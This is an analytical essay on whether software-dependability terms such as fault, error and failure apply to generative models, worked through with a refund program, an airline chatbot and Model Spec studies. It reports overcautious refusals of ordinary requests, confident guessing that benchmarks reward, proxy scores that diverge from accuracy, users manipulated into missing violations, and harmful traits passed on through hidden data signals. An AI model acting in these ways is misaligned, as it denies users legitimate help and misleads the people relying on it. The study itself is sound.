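# Do the concepts of fault, defect and accident from software dependability fit learned generative models?

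## The vocabulary of dependability, and what a generative model is

Software dependability is the branch of engineering that studies how computing systems go wrong and how far people can trust them. It supplies terms for trouble (fault, error, failure, accident), ways of measuring it, and methods for showing that a system is fit for use, such as the assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell) traces one of the field's main ideas to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, in an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, advised having separate human computers repeat each calculation, if possible by different methods. The first electronic machines had parts so unreliable that some designers built circuits in triplicate and took a majority vote. From the 1970s on, researchers extended the same ideas to programs.

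The vocabulary therefore developed to describe circuits that break and programs that people write line by line. A generative model is instead a trained neural network that produces text, images or actions by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chat assistants. When such a model goes wrong, people still speak of bugs, defects and accidents. Whether those words keep an exact meaning when applied to generative models depends on what they originally meant and on how the models work.

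### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions, which grew out of more than twenty years of committee work on terminology. A system is anything that interacts with other things across a boundary, from a single logic gate to a network with its human operators. Its function is what people intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. Its service is its behaviour as users perceive it, where a user can be a person or another system. Service is correct when it implements the function, whether or not it matches the specification, so a system can follow a bad specification exactly and still fail.

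They then use these ideas to define three main terms. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, where "state" includes stored data, computation in progress, communication and physical condition. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

That last phrase leaves people to decide where to stop tracing causes. Someone can always ask why the programmer slipped, and then why the training course was so short. In the earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion." A repair shop and a semiconductor physicist may stop at different causes and so name different faults for the same breakdown.

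A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and active when it does. The error may then turn into further errors inside the system, which is called propagation. If one of them reaches the service interface, the boundary where users receive the service, the system fails. Many errors never reach it. When a component fails, its failure is a fault for the system that contains it, so the chain starts again one level up.

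Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, such as whether the fault arose in development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether anyone meant harm. The criteria would allow 256 combinations, of which they judge 31 likely. They accept "bug", "defect" and "flaw" as short names for particular kinds of fault. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". They also give a more practical criterion, that failures must be no more frequent or severe than is acceptable, so a system can fail occasionally and still be dependable.

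Other documents use the same words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes the inconsistency and follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes before the fault. Both schemes describe the same sequence (a programmer makes a mistake, the code is wrong as a result, and running it puts the machine in a wrong state), but the 2004 usage applies "error" to the last step, the wrong state of the system under study.

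### A wrong sign in five lines

Suppose an airline refunds the full price of a ticket if the passenger cancels no more than 24 hours after booking, counted in whole hours, and otherwise refunds nothing. A programmer writes:

```python
def refund(price, hours):
    amount = 0
    if hours < 24:
        amount = price
    return amount
```

The fault is one character, the sign on the third line, which should be `<=`. In the taxonomy's terms, it is a human-made, non-malicious development fault in software.

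| Price | Hours since booking | Refund owed | Refund returned | State of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 300 | 300 | fault dormant |
| 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 | fault dormant |
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | fault active, error, no failure |
| 300 | 24 | 300 | 0 | fault active, error, failure |

With 10 hours, the computer executes the faulty line, but the comparison gives the same result with either sign because 10 is below 24. A fault is activated only when it produces an error. With 24 hours, the comparison is false when it should be true, and that wrong truth value is the error. The error propagates when the program skips the fourth line, `amount` stays at zero, and the last line returns that zero across the interface. A passenger who should get 300 gets nothing, without any warning. For the free ticket in the third row, the comparison is also wrong, but the error doesn't affect the result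 because the correct refund is zero.

Avižienis and colleagues group the remedies into four means. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, for instance by requiring programmers to copy every boundary case from the written policy into the code. Fault removal finds and corrects faults that are already there. A tester tries exactly 24 hours, sees 0 instead of 300, traces the result to the sign, changes it, and reruns the tests in case the repair broke something. Fault tolerance tries to deliver correct service even if a fault is present. A second copy of the same program would not help here, because it would have the same wrong sign, but a version that another team wrote independently might give a different result at 24 hours, and the payment system could then hold the claim for a clerk. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what their effects will be. If one paid cancellation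 in 500 falls in that hour, the airline can expect to underpay about one in 500 of these customers until someone corrects the line.

All of this is straightforward because someone wrote down the refund rule beforehand and because a single character causes the failure. Correcting that character removes the failure for every passenger.

### Training

People write the program for a generative model, but it only lays out a long series of arithmetic operations and has no line about refunds. The program leaves most of the numbers in these operations blank, and training sets them. These numbers are called weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six openly released language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The smallest has about 1.1 billion weights and the largest has 379 billion.

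Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and progressively smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

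Pretraining, the first and longest stage, consists of this prediction task on a huge body of text. The training software hides what comes next, reads off the probability that the network gave to the token that really followed, and computes a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. If the next word was "participants" and the network had given it a probability of 8%, that position adds 2.53 to the loss; at 50% it would add only 0.69. The software then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. The formula has no term for truth or for any airline's policy, so a false sentence that is common on the web shapes the weights in the same way as a true one.

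*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run in full. The model, which has 32 billion weights, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. These three stages took about 47 days. The whole run, from the start of training to the evaluation of a finished reasoning model, took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, at a cost the paper estimates at $2.75 million. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining alone.

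The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about later training, gives this example and describes three ways to train a base model to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same prediction task on example requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses people's choices between pairs of answers. Often a second network, the reward model, first learns to predict those choices and then scores new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, for example by checking a mathematical result or running tests on generated code. Olmo 3's reasoning model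 went through all three, in that order.

Each of these methods substitutes something a computer can score for what the developers want, and the two can diverge. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Developers often make repairs through training as well. *K2-Horizon* reports that long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops. The developers then briefly trained the models further on preference pairs drawn from the models' own looping outputs. This changed the probabilities of outputs, whereas the airline's programmer could have changed a sign.

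### Sampling and the service configuration

The weights are fixed once training ends. To produce a reply, the serving software feeds the conversation so far into the network, which outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it samples a stop token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Image models and robot-control models can work differently inside, but they also sample their output from a learned distribution.

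A setting called temperature, $\tau$, reshapes the distribution before each draw. If the network gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose that at some point in a reply only two tokens are possible, "cannot" with a probability of 98% and "can" with 2%, at temperature $\tau = 1$. The probability of "can" drops to 0.04% at $\tau = 0.5$ and rises to 12.5% at $\tau = 2$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the most likely token is always chosen, and in principle identical inputs then give identical outputs, but Barolo warns that the text becomes dull and repetitive. A low temperature makes output more predictable, which helps only where the most likely token is also the right one. If a wrong token has a probability of 60% and there is only one alternative, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the wrong token's probability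 to 69%. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability.

Companies that build on someone else's model can no longer always control these settings, and the provider then decides how the output is drawn. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of documentation for a web framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a request that sets a temperature, while Gemini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode ignore the setting without notice. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the remaining control on that model, an effort scale from "low" to "max".

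A generative system includes more than the weights. The operator can use a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation, to tell the model which company it works for and what to refuse. Filters block some requests or replies. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and pastes passages into the context, the text the network receives. To use a tool, the model outputs structured text that names a function and its inputs. The surrounding application then runs the function and adds the result to the context before the next draw. The weights also come in versions. The *K2-Horizon* team released 23 builds of its six models with the weights rounded to lower precision to save memory, and Verma describes how such rounding changed which of a model's internal sub-networks processed the text.

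The service configuration consists of the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval, filters, tools and serving software. The refund program maps an input to one output, whereas a service built on a generative model maps a request $x$ and a configuration $c$ to a probability distribution $P(y \mid x, c)$ over replies $y$. Each customer receives one reply drawn from that distribution.

### The airline's assistant

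Suppose the same airline uses a generative model to answer questions in its website's chat window. For every request, a retrieval system adds the airline's refund page to the model's context. The page contains the 24-hour rule but nothing about illness. In 10,000 separate conversations, a tester sends the same message, in which a customer who fell ill and cancelled a non-refundable ticket three days after booking asks for a refund.

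About 9,800 of the replies correctly state that no refund is due. The other 200 or so (2%) are just as courteous but describe a medical refund, payable within 30 days with a doctor's note. The airline has never had such a rule. The service configuration was the same for every sample, the hardware worked, and the serving software drew tokens as its programmers intended.

Each of the 200 replies is an obvious candidate for a failure, provided that someone has settled what correct service means for a question like this one. The error is harder to locate. In the refund program, the error was a wrong truth value. Here it could be the token that tipped the reply towards a refund, at the moment the software drew it, or the small probability that the network gave to that token, which was also there during the 9,800 good replies. An investigator could name any of several things as the fault: the weights,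 though no single one looks wrong; pages in the training text about other airlines' medical refunds; a reward that favoured accommodating answers; the temperature; or the decision to use a sampler where a lookup table would have been enough. Which of these, if any, corresponds to the sign on the third line?

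## Failure and specification: when is an output wrong?

Most people would readily say that the 200 replies promising a medical refund are wrong. Some engineers would still avoid the word "bug", because they doubt that a learned model has a specification to depart from. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) explains the reasons for this view in detail.

### No specification, no bug

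Kästner starts from a question that anyone who calls a program correct has to answer: correct with regard to what? For ordinary software, the answer is a specification. His example is a function that returns the date after a given date. The specification fixes the right output for every valid input, so a single wrong date is a bug, even if the developers decide that it isn't worth fixing. No tester would accept a function that got 99% of dates right. From there the argument runs as follows:

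1. A bug is a departure from a specification.
2. People use machine learning where they cannot write a specification, because the problem is too complex or nobody knows the rules. Developers of a model that looks for cancer in radiology images have a goal and some labelled examples, but no rules that fix the right output for each image.
3. A wrong prediction by such a model therefore departs from no specification, and is not a bug.
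4. The sensible thing to ask about a model is whether its predictions, mistakes included, are good enough for some purpose.

In software engineering, verification means checking a program against its specification, and validation means checking that a system meets its users' needs. If the specification calls for Gregorian dates but the customer wanted dates in the Hebrew calendar, a correct date function passes verification and fails validation. Kästner holds that only validation makes sense for learned models, and he recommends dropping the term "model bug". He also denies that randomness makes these models hard to specify, since most of them return the same output for the same input. This applies to generative models too, because an assistant that always chose the most likely token would be just as hard to specify.

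Kästner's argument fits how people treat models. A cancer model that is right on 90% of test images may be useful, and nobody discards it over one missed tumour. But the argument uses "specification" in two senses. One is a set of rules for working out the right output, which nobody has for radiology images. The other is a statement that defines the right output, whether or not anyone can compute it, such as "return true exactly when the patient has cancer". A biopsy can then show whether an individual output is right. Kästner writes of "wrong predictions", which presupposes some standard of this weaker sort. He also concedes that comprehensive specifications are rare in ordinary software, where engineers routinely work from vague and incomplete texts. Learned models therefore differ from ordinary software in degree, though the difference is large for open-ended text, because no test comparable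 to a biopsy can establish whether a reply is tactful.

### Judging by function

The 2004 taxonomy avoids part of the difficulty because it defines correct service by what people intend the system to do, not by the written specification. If users find a service unacceptable even though it complies with its specification, Avižienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault, such as an omission, an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake. People may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues write that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

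On this definition, a model can fail even without a specification. If people deploy it for a purpose, a missed tumour is a failure, and so is an invented refund rule. Kästner's practical advice still applies, but to dependability failures. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a service failure, which is a single departure from correct service, from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A cancer model that errs on 10% of images produces many service failures, but no dependability failure if the hospital accepted that rate beforehand. A bug is a kind of fault, which is a cause of failures rather than a failure itself, so someone can consistently hold that an output is a failure and that the model contains no bug.

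The definition is hard to apply when people intend different things for the same system. The airline wants accurate answers and fewer calls to its staff. The customer wants the money back, and the company that trained the model wants something that thousands of other businesses can use. Avižienis and colleagues tell an investigator to look at what people intended, but not whose intention counts when they conflict. And if people can treat every disappointment as evidence, after the fact, of what they "really" wanted, nobody can ever show that a system worked. Written specifications are valuable because they commit people in advance to what counts as correct, and even an incomplete one commits them on some points.

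### Partial specifications and the oracle problem

Somebody or something also has to apply a written rule. An oracle is the procedure that decides whether an output is a failure, and software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of finding the expected output for each test input. The refund program has an easy oracle, which works out the refund from the policy and compares it with the program's output. The assistant's 9,800 correct replies may come in thousands of different wordings, so an exact comparison with a reference answer would reject nearly all of them. A clerk can read the replies, but this is slow. A second language model can also read them, but it makes mistakes, and any failure rate then has to allow for those mistakes. The refund rule is definite, so these difficulties don't come from vagueness about what is correct.

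Testers can sidestep part of the problem with invariants, which are statements that should hold for every output even when nobody knows the right one. For the date function, the next day's number should be either 1 or one more than today's. A metamorphic relation is an invariant that links the outputs for related inputs. Kästner gives its general form as

$$\forall x:\; h(f(x)) = f(g(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is a prescribed change to the input, and $h$ is the change that should follow in the output. If $g$ crops the edge of a radiology image and $h$ leaves the output unchanged, the diagnosis must be the same before and after cropping. If $g$ turns "A is B" into "A is not B", then $h$ should turn a positive sentiment rating into a negative one. Some relations are inequalities. For example, if two customers differ only in income, a credit model should never suggest a lower limit for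 the one who earns more. Testers can check all of these relations without labelled examples.

Kästner calls invariants partial specifications, so even on his account learned models have some specification. He adds that developers seldom enforce invariants strictly on a model. Developers instead count how often the model breaks an invariant, whereas in an ordinary program a single violation is a bug.

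Sampling requires a further change. The airline's refund rule has no exception for illness, so mentioning an illness should not affect whether a reply promises a refund. Suppose a tester sends the customer's message once with the illness and once without it, and compares the two replies. If the illness has no effect and every reply promises a refund with probability 2%, exactly one of the two replies will still promise a refund in $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 3.9\%$ of such pairs. A single mismatched pair therefore doesn't show that the illness had an effect.

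The tester has to state the relation in terms of probabilities instead. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that a reply to message $x$ promises a refund, and let $g(x)$ be the same message without the mention of the illness. The requirement becomes $r(x) = r(g(x))$. Suppose the tester samples 10,000 replies to each message. If 200 replies promise a refund when the illness is mentioned and 10 do when it isn't, the assistant breaks the relation, and the tester can discover this without knowing the refund rule. If 200 replies in each set promise a refund, the relation appears to hold even though all 400 of those promises are wrong.

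An invariant about single replies needs no such translation. For example, "No reply promises a kind of refund that is missing from the refund page" applies to every draw, and one draw can violate it. Someone still has to read the reply and the page to check it, but that is easier than composing the ideal answer.

Another way around the oracle problem is differential testing, which compares a system's outputs with those of a second system. Kästner warns that models trained on the same data often make similar mistakes, which makes agreement between two of them weaker evidence that their outputs are correct.

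### Behaviour documents as specifications

Since 2024 OpenAI has published a Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. It serves as a specification because, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), readers can use it to judge whether a model's behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and it is "an interface, not an implementation". Its central chain of command ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers (the companies that build on the model) and from users. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, but defaults apply only until a developer or user asks for something else. Within those limits, the airline's system prompt becomes part of the standard for judging its assistant.

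The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. In January 2026, Anthropic had similarly replaced a list of short principles for its Claude models with a long constitution that mostly explains its reasons and relies on judgement, but includes a few absolute prohibitions. Broad values may describe the intended function better than detailed rules do, but an oracle has more to decide when it applies them.

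Such a document can settle many questions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces ConstitutionEval, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether models follow a constitution. With the constitution in its context, the openly released model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the intended answer to 98.3% of 240 questions, including all 80 in the hardest group. However, real conversations do not come with a fixed set of options.

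Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where a model specification fails. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that earlier researchers had found in conversations with Claude, and had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers used the spread of scores to measure how much the twelve models disagreed. Three judge models, each given the complete Model Spec, then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer counted against the model only if a majority of judges flagged it as non-compliant or ambiguous.

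| Source of the 1,000 sampled requests | All five answers pass | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All generated requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five different answers all break the rules, Zhang and colleagues suspect a flaw in the rules themselves. They found that the instruction to "assume best intentions" repeatedly conflicted with safety restrictions. If a request could serve either legitimate research or harm, answering it breaks the restrictions and refusing it breaks the instruction. In the 2004 taxonomy, this inconsistency is a specification fault. Although no reply can comply with both rules, one may still serve the intended function better than another.

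Shared violations do not always mean that the document is faulty. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a tension between factual accuracy and the rule that models should present views from anywhere on the opinion spectrum. But the five models come from one company and may share a behavior that breaks a clear rule. The percentages also don't measure ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict.

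The judges' own disagreements are more telling for the oracle problem. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average. The judges flagged about 40% of answers, so random verdicts in the same proportions would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

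Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the text rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy.

Two other teams measured compliance more directly. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic (its 2023 constitution) and Google. They required each company's model to satisfy that company's document, as judged by the company's own model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's document and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64% on Google's. The paper gives both 74% and 79% for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's. The researchers acknowledge that this test sets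 a minimum standard. A model that misreads a rule in the same way when answering and when judging will pass.

The same team found that wording affected how well the test worked. Compliance with an instruction to keep refusals to about one sentence was easy to judge, and most models outside the GPT family did badly on it. With a broader statement about preventing imminent harm, judges marked down replies that the researchers thought followed its spirit.

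OpenAI's test is newer and covers the Model Spec clause by clause. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 prompts for 225 clauses. A grader model scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by frequency in real use. They also gave the grader a short rubric for each prompt. They write that the Model Spec alone is sufficient in theory, but that the rubrics made grading more accurate. The grader therefore applied a specification that was partly outside the published document.

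The standard also changes. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and it treats trained behaviour that conflicts with the Spec as a serious bug, which it can fix by changing either the behaviour or the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision on 18 August, which clarified how a model should handle false premises. A failure report needs to name the version of the Spec, because a reply can be a failure under one edition but acceptable under the previous one. Adding text to the Spec does not necessarily help with hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the October examples have overdetermined answers and give little guidance on difficult decisions.

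### Underspecification is a different problem

Machine learning researchers use the similar word "underspecification" for something else. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. They trained image models that differed only in the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. The models scored almost alike on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted photographs, or on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

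Training does not fully constrain the model here, though the standard for judging outputs may be entirely clear. The airline could train two assistants from different seeds, find that each answers 98% of its test questions correctly, and learn after launch that one invents medical refunds while the other invents a free name change. Both contradict written policy, so rewriting the refund page would not fix the problem. Adding test questions about illness and name changes would at least distinguish the two assistants.

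The two problems can also occur together, which makes the results of Zhang and colleagues harder to interpret. They treat disagreement among OpenAI's models as a sign that the Model Spec is ambiguous, because ambiguous rules give inconsistent training signals. But the five models also differ in size, age and training, so they could disagree about a rule that every human reader understands the same way.

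### A chatbot in court, a refusal, a poem and a guess

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a reply much like the invented medical refund. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

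The tribunal compared the chatbot's reply with the airline's own policy and asked whether a customer could reasonably rely on it, which is close to judging by function. It did not need a specification of the chatbot or an account of how it worked, and the decision does not establish that a generative model was involved. A failure alone was not enough for the claim, because Moffatt also had to show negligence, reliance and a loss. If a customer had read the same reply and ignored it, the reply would still have been a failure of the service, but the customer would have had no claim. Customers may also never learn that a reply was wrong. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes more generally that users can fail to notice a violation, for instance when a model has manipulated them.

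Some refusals are clearly failures, while others are open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues found that some large models refused to write an example with "unsafe" types in Rust, where "unsafe" is a standard technical term. Answering such questions is plainly part of a programming assistant's function, so the refusal is a failure. Another model declined when a user asked it to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in current slang with emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal acceptable under a clause that lets an assistant push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it as a violation of a clause that lets users transform their own material. The specification supports both verdicts, so further testing of the model cannot settle which is right. Someone with authority over the specification has to decide.

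For a poem, the checkable part may be very small. In an example from Guo and Wolfe, a developer has instructed the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic ones to choose from. Under the rubric, one haiku complies and any other response is a failure, regardless of quality. The haiku's quality is a matter of fit in Kästner's sense. It can be better or worse, but it does not fail unless someone sets a threshold, and readers may reasonably set different ones.

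A confident guess that turns out to be right is harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks how late the airline's desk in Lisbon stays open on Sundays. Retrieval finds nothing, and the assistant says without hedging that the desk closes at ten, which happens to be true. The reply is correct according to the opening hours, but it fails the Model Spec's value of honesty and transparency, which, as Newsroom America summarises it, includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. The case resembles the free ticket in the refund program, where a wrong comparison still produced the right amount.

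If 60 out of 100 guesses an assistant makes about opening hours are right, a test oracle that checks replies only against the actual hours will pass 60 and fail 40, although the assistant had no better grounds for the correct replies than for the wrong ones. A tester also cannot identify a guess from the text of one reply, because the model might have learned the hours from its training data. The tester has to collect many equally confident replies and compare how sure they sound with how often they are right.

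## Fault and defect: is there something in the model to find and remove?

Once the airline has decided that the promise of a medical refund is a failure, its engineers will want to find the cause and remove it. In the refund program the cause was a wrong sign, and it met four conditions that people tend to assume when they speak of a bug:

- Prior existence: the wrong sign was in the program before any passenger lost money.
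- Location: a programmer can point to the character on the third line.
- Clean removal: changing `<` to `<=` corrects the refund at 24 hours and alters no other result.
- A sound counterpart: a correct program, which someone could have written in the first place, does not contain the wrong sign.

In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues call any adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error a fault, so a cause can be a fault without meeting all of these conditions. Faults in ordinary programs don't always meet them either. If a programmer forgets a case, the fault is missing code, which has no definite location, and repairs to old code often break something else. But debugging works because most software faults come close to meeting the conditions.

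An investigator could blame the assistant's code, training data, training objective, weights or system prompt. The table has two rows for code because a fault in training code leaves traces that a fault in serving code does not.

| Candidate | Prior existence | Location | Clean removal | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in serving code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bug in training code | yes | yes | only by training again | yes |
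| Bad training data | yes | sometimes | only by training again | sometimes |
| Training objective | yes | yes | no | disputed |
| Weights | yes | rarely | not reliably | unclear |
| System prompt | yes | usually | partly | usually |

### Code and data

Faults in serving code are ordinary software faults. Suppose a programming error makes the retrieval software cut off every page after 500 words, so the refund rule never reaches the model. A one-line correction restores the rule without changing the model. Post-mortems from AI companies describe real cases of this kind, some hard to reproduce.

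Correcting a fault in training code does not repair a model already trained with it. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) imagines a script that prepares training text and replaces every `cout`, the usual output command in C++, with Python's `print`. A model trained on the result would consistently write broken C++. The fault has an exact location in the script and takes a minute to correct, but the finished model's weights already reflect the altered text, so the developers have to train it further or start again. Olmo 3's full training run took about 56 days, and D'Amour's experiments with random seeds suggest that a new run may produce a model with different weaknesses.

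Bad data can be just as easy to locate, for instance if someone has planted a web page with a forged refund policy. But the pages that may have led to the assistant's false promise accurately describe other airlines' medical refunds, and a good training collection would include them.

Sometimes no single item in the training data looks wrong. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a "teacher" model that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions generated sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make its answers harmful. An inspector could read the whole data set without finding a sequence to delete, because the problem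 lies in which model generated the numbers.

### The training objective

A model can also produce false statements when its training code does what its programmers intended and every sentence in its training data is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this, and their *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) revises the proof and tests it further. A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

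The proof compares writing with sorting. Take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a text drawn from the model belongs to $E$. Now mix texts for a sorting test: half are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from $E$. Any language model can do the sorting. Count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of texts that this procedure sorts wrongly, then

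$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The inequality follows from how the model divides its probability between valid texts and errors. The sorting procedure wrongly rejects valid texts that fall below the threshold. If $\delta$ is zero, the model puts as much probability below the threshold as real text does. The valid texts there can account for only a little of it, at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest falls on errors. Errors above the threshold add to the model's total probability of error, since the model gives each of them at least $1/|E|$, twice their weight in the sorting test.

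An unknown birthday shows the size of the effect. Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model has learned only that a date belongs in the sentence. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and no date reaches it. The procedure therefore rejects every date, including the valid one, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. Nothing lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

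A model that always produced "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows this because the model's $\delta$ would be large. But pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever $\delta$ is not zero, raising or lowering the probability of all texts above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the loss.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this matters with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of facts missing from the sample. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data.

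*Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of this theorem: that a calibrated model must hallucinate, and that it does so at about the rate at which missing facts come up. Without an extra assumption about regularity, the earlier bound became vacuous for a large enough collection of text. The error terms in the 2025 theorem shrink as the collection grows, but the theorem still describes a stylised world in which facts follow no pattern.

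Pretraining is only the first stage, and later stages could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading works against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such a scheme, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an honest abstention earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right pays only when

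$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of three points, guessing pays only above 75%.

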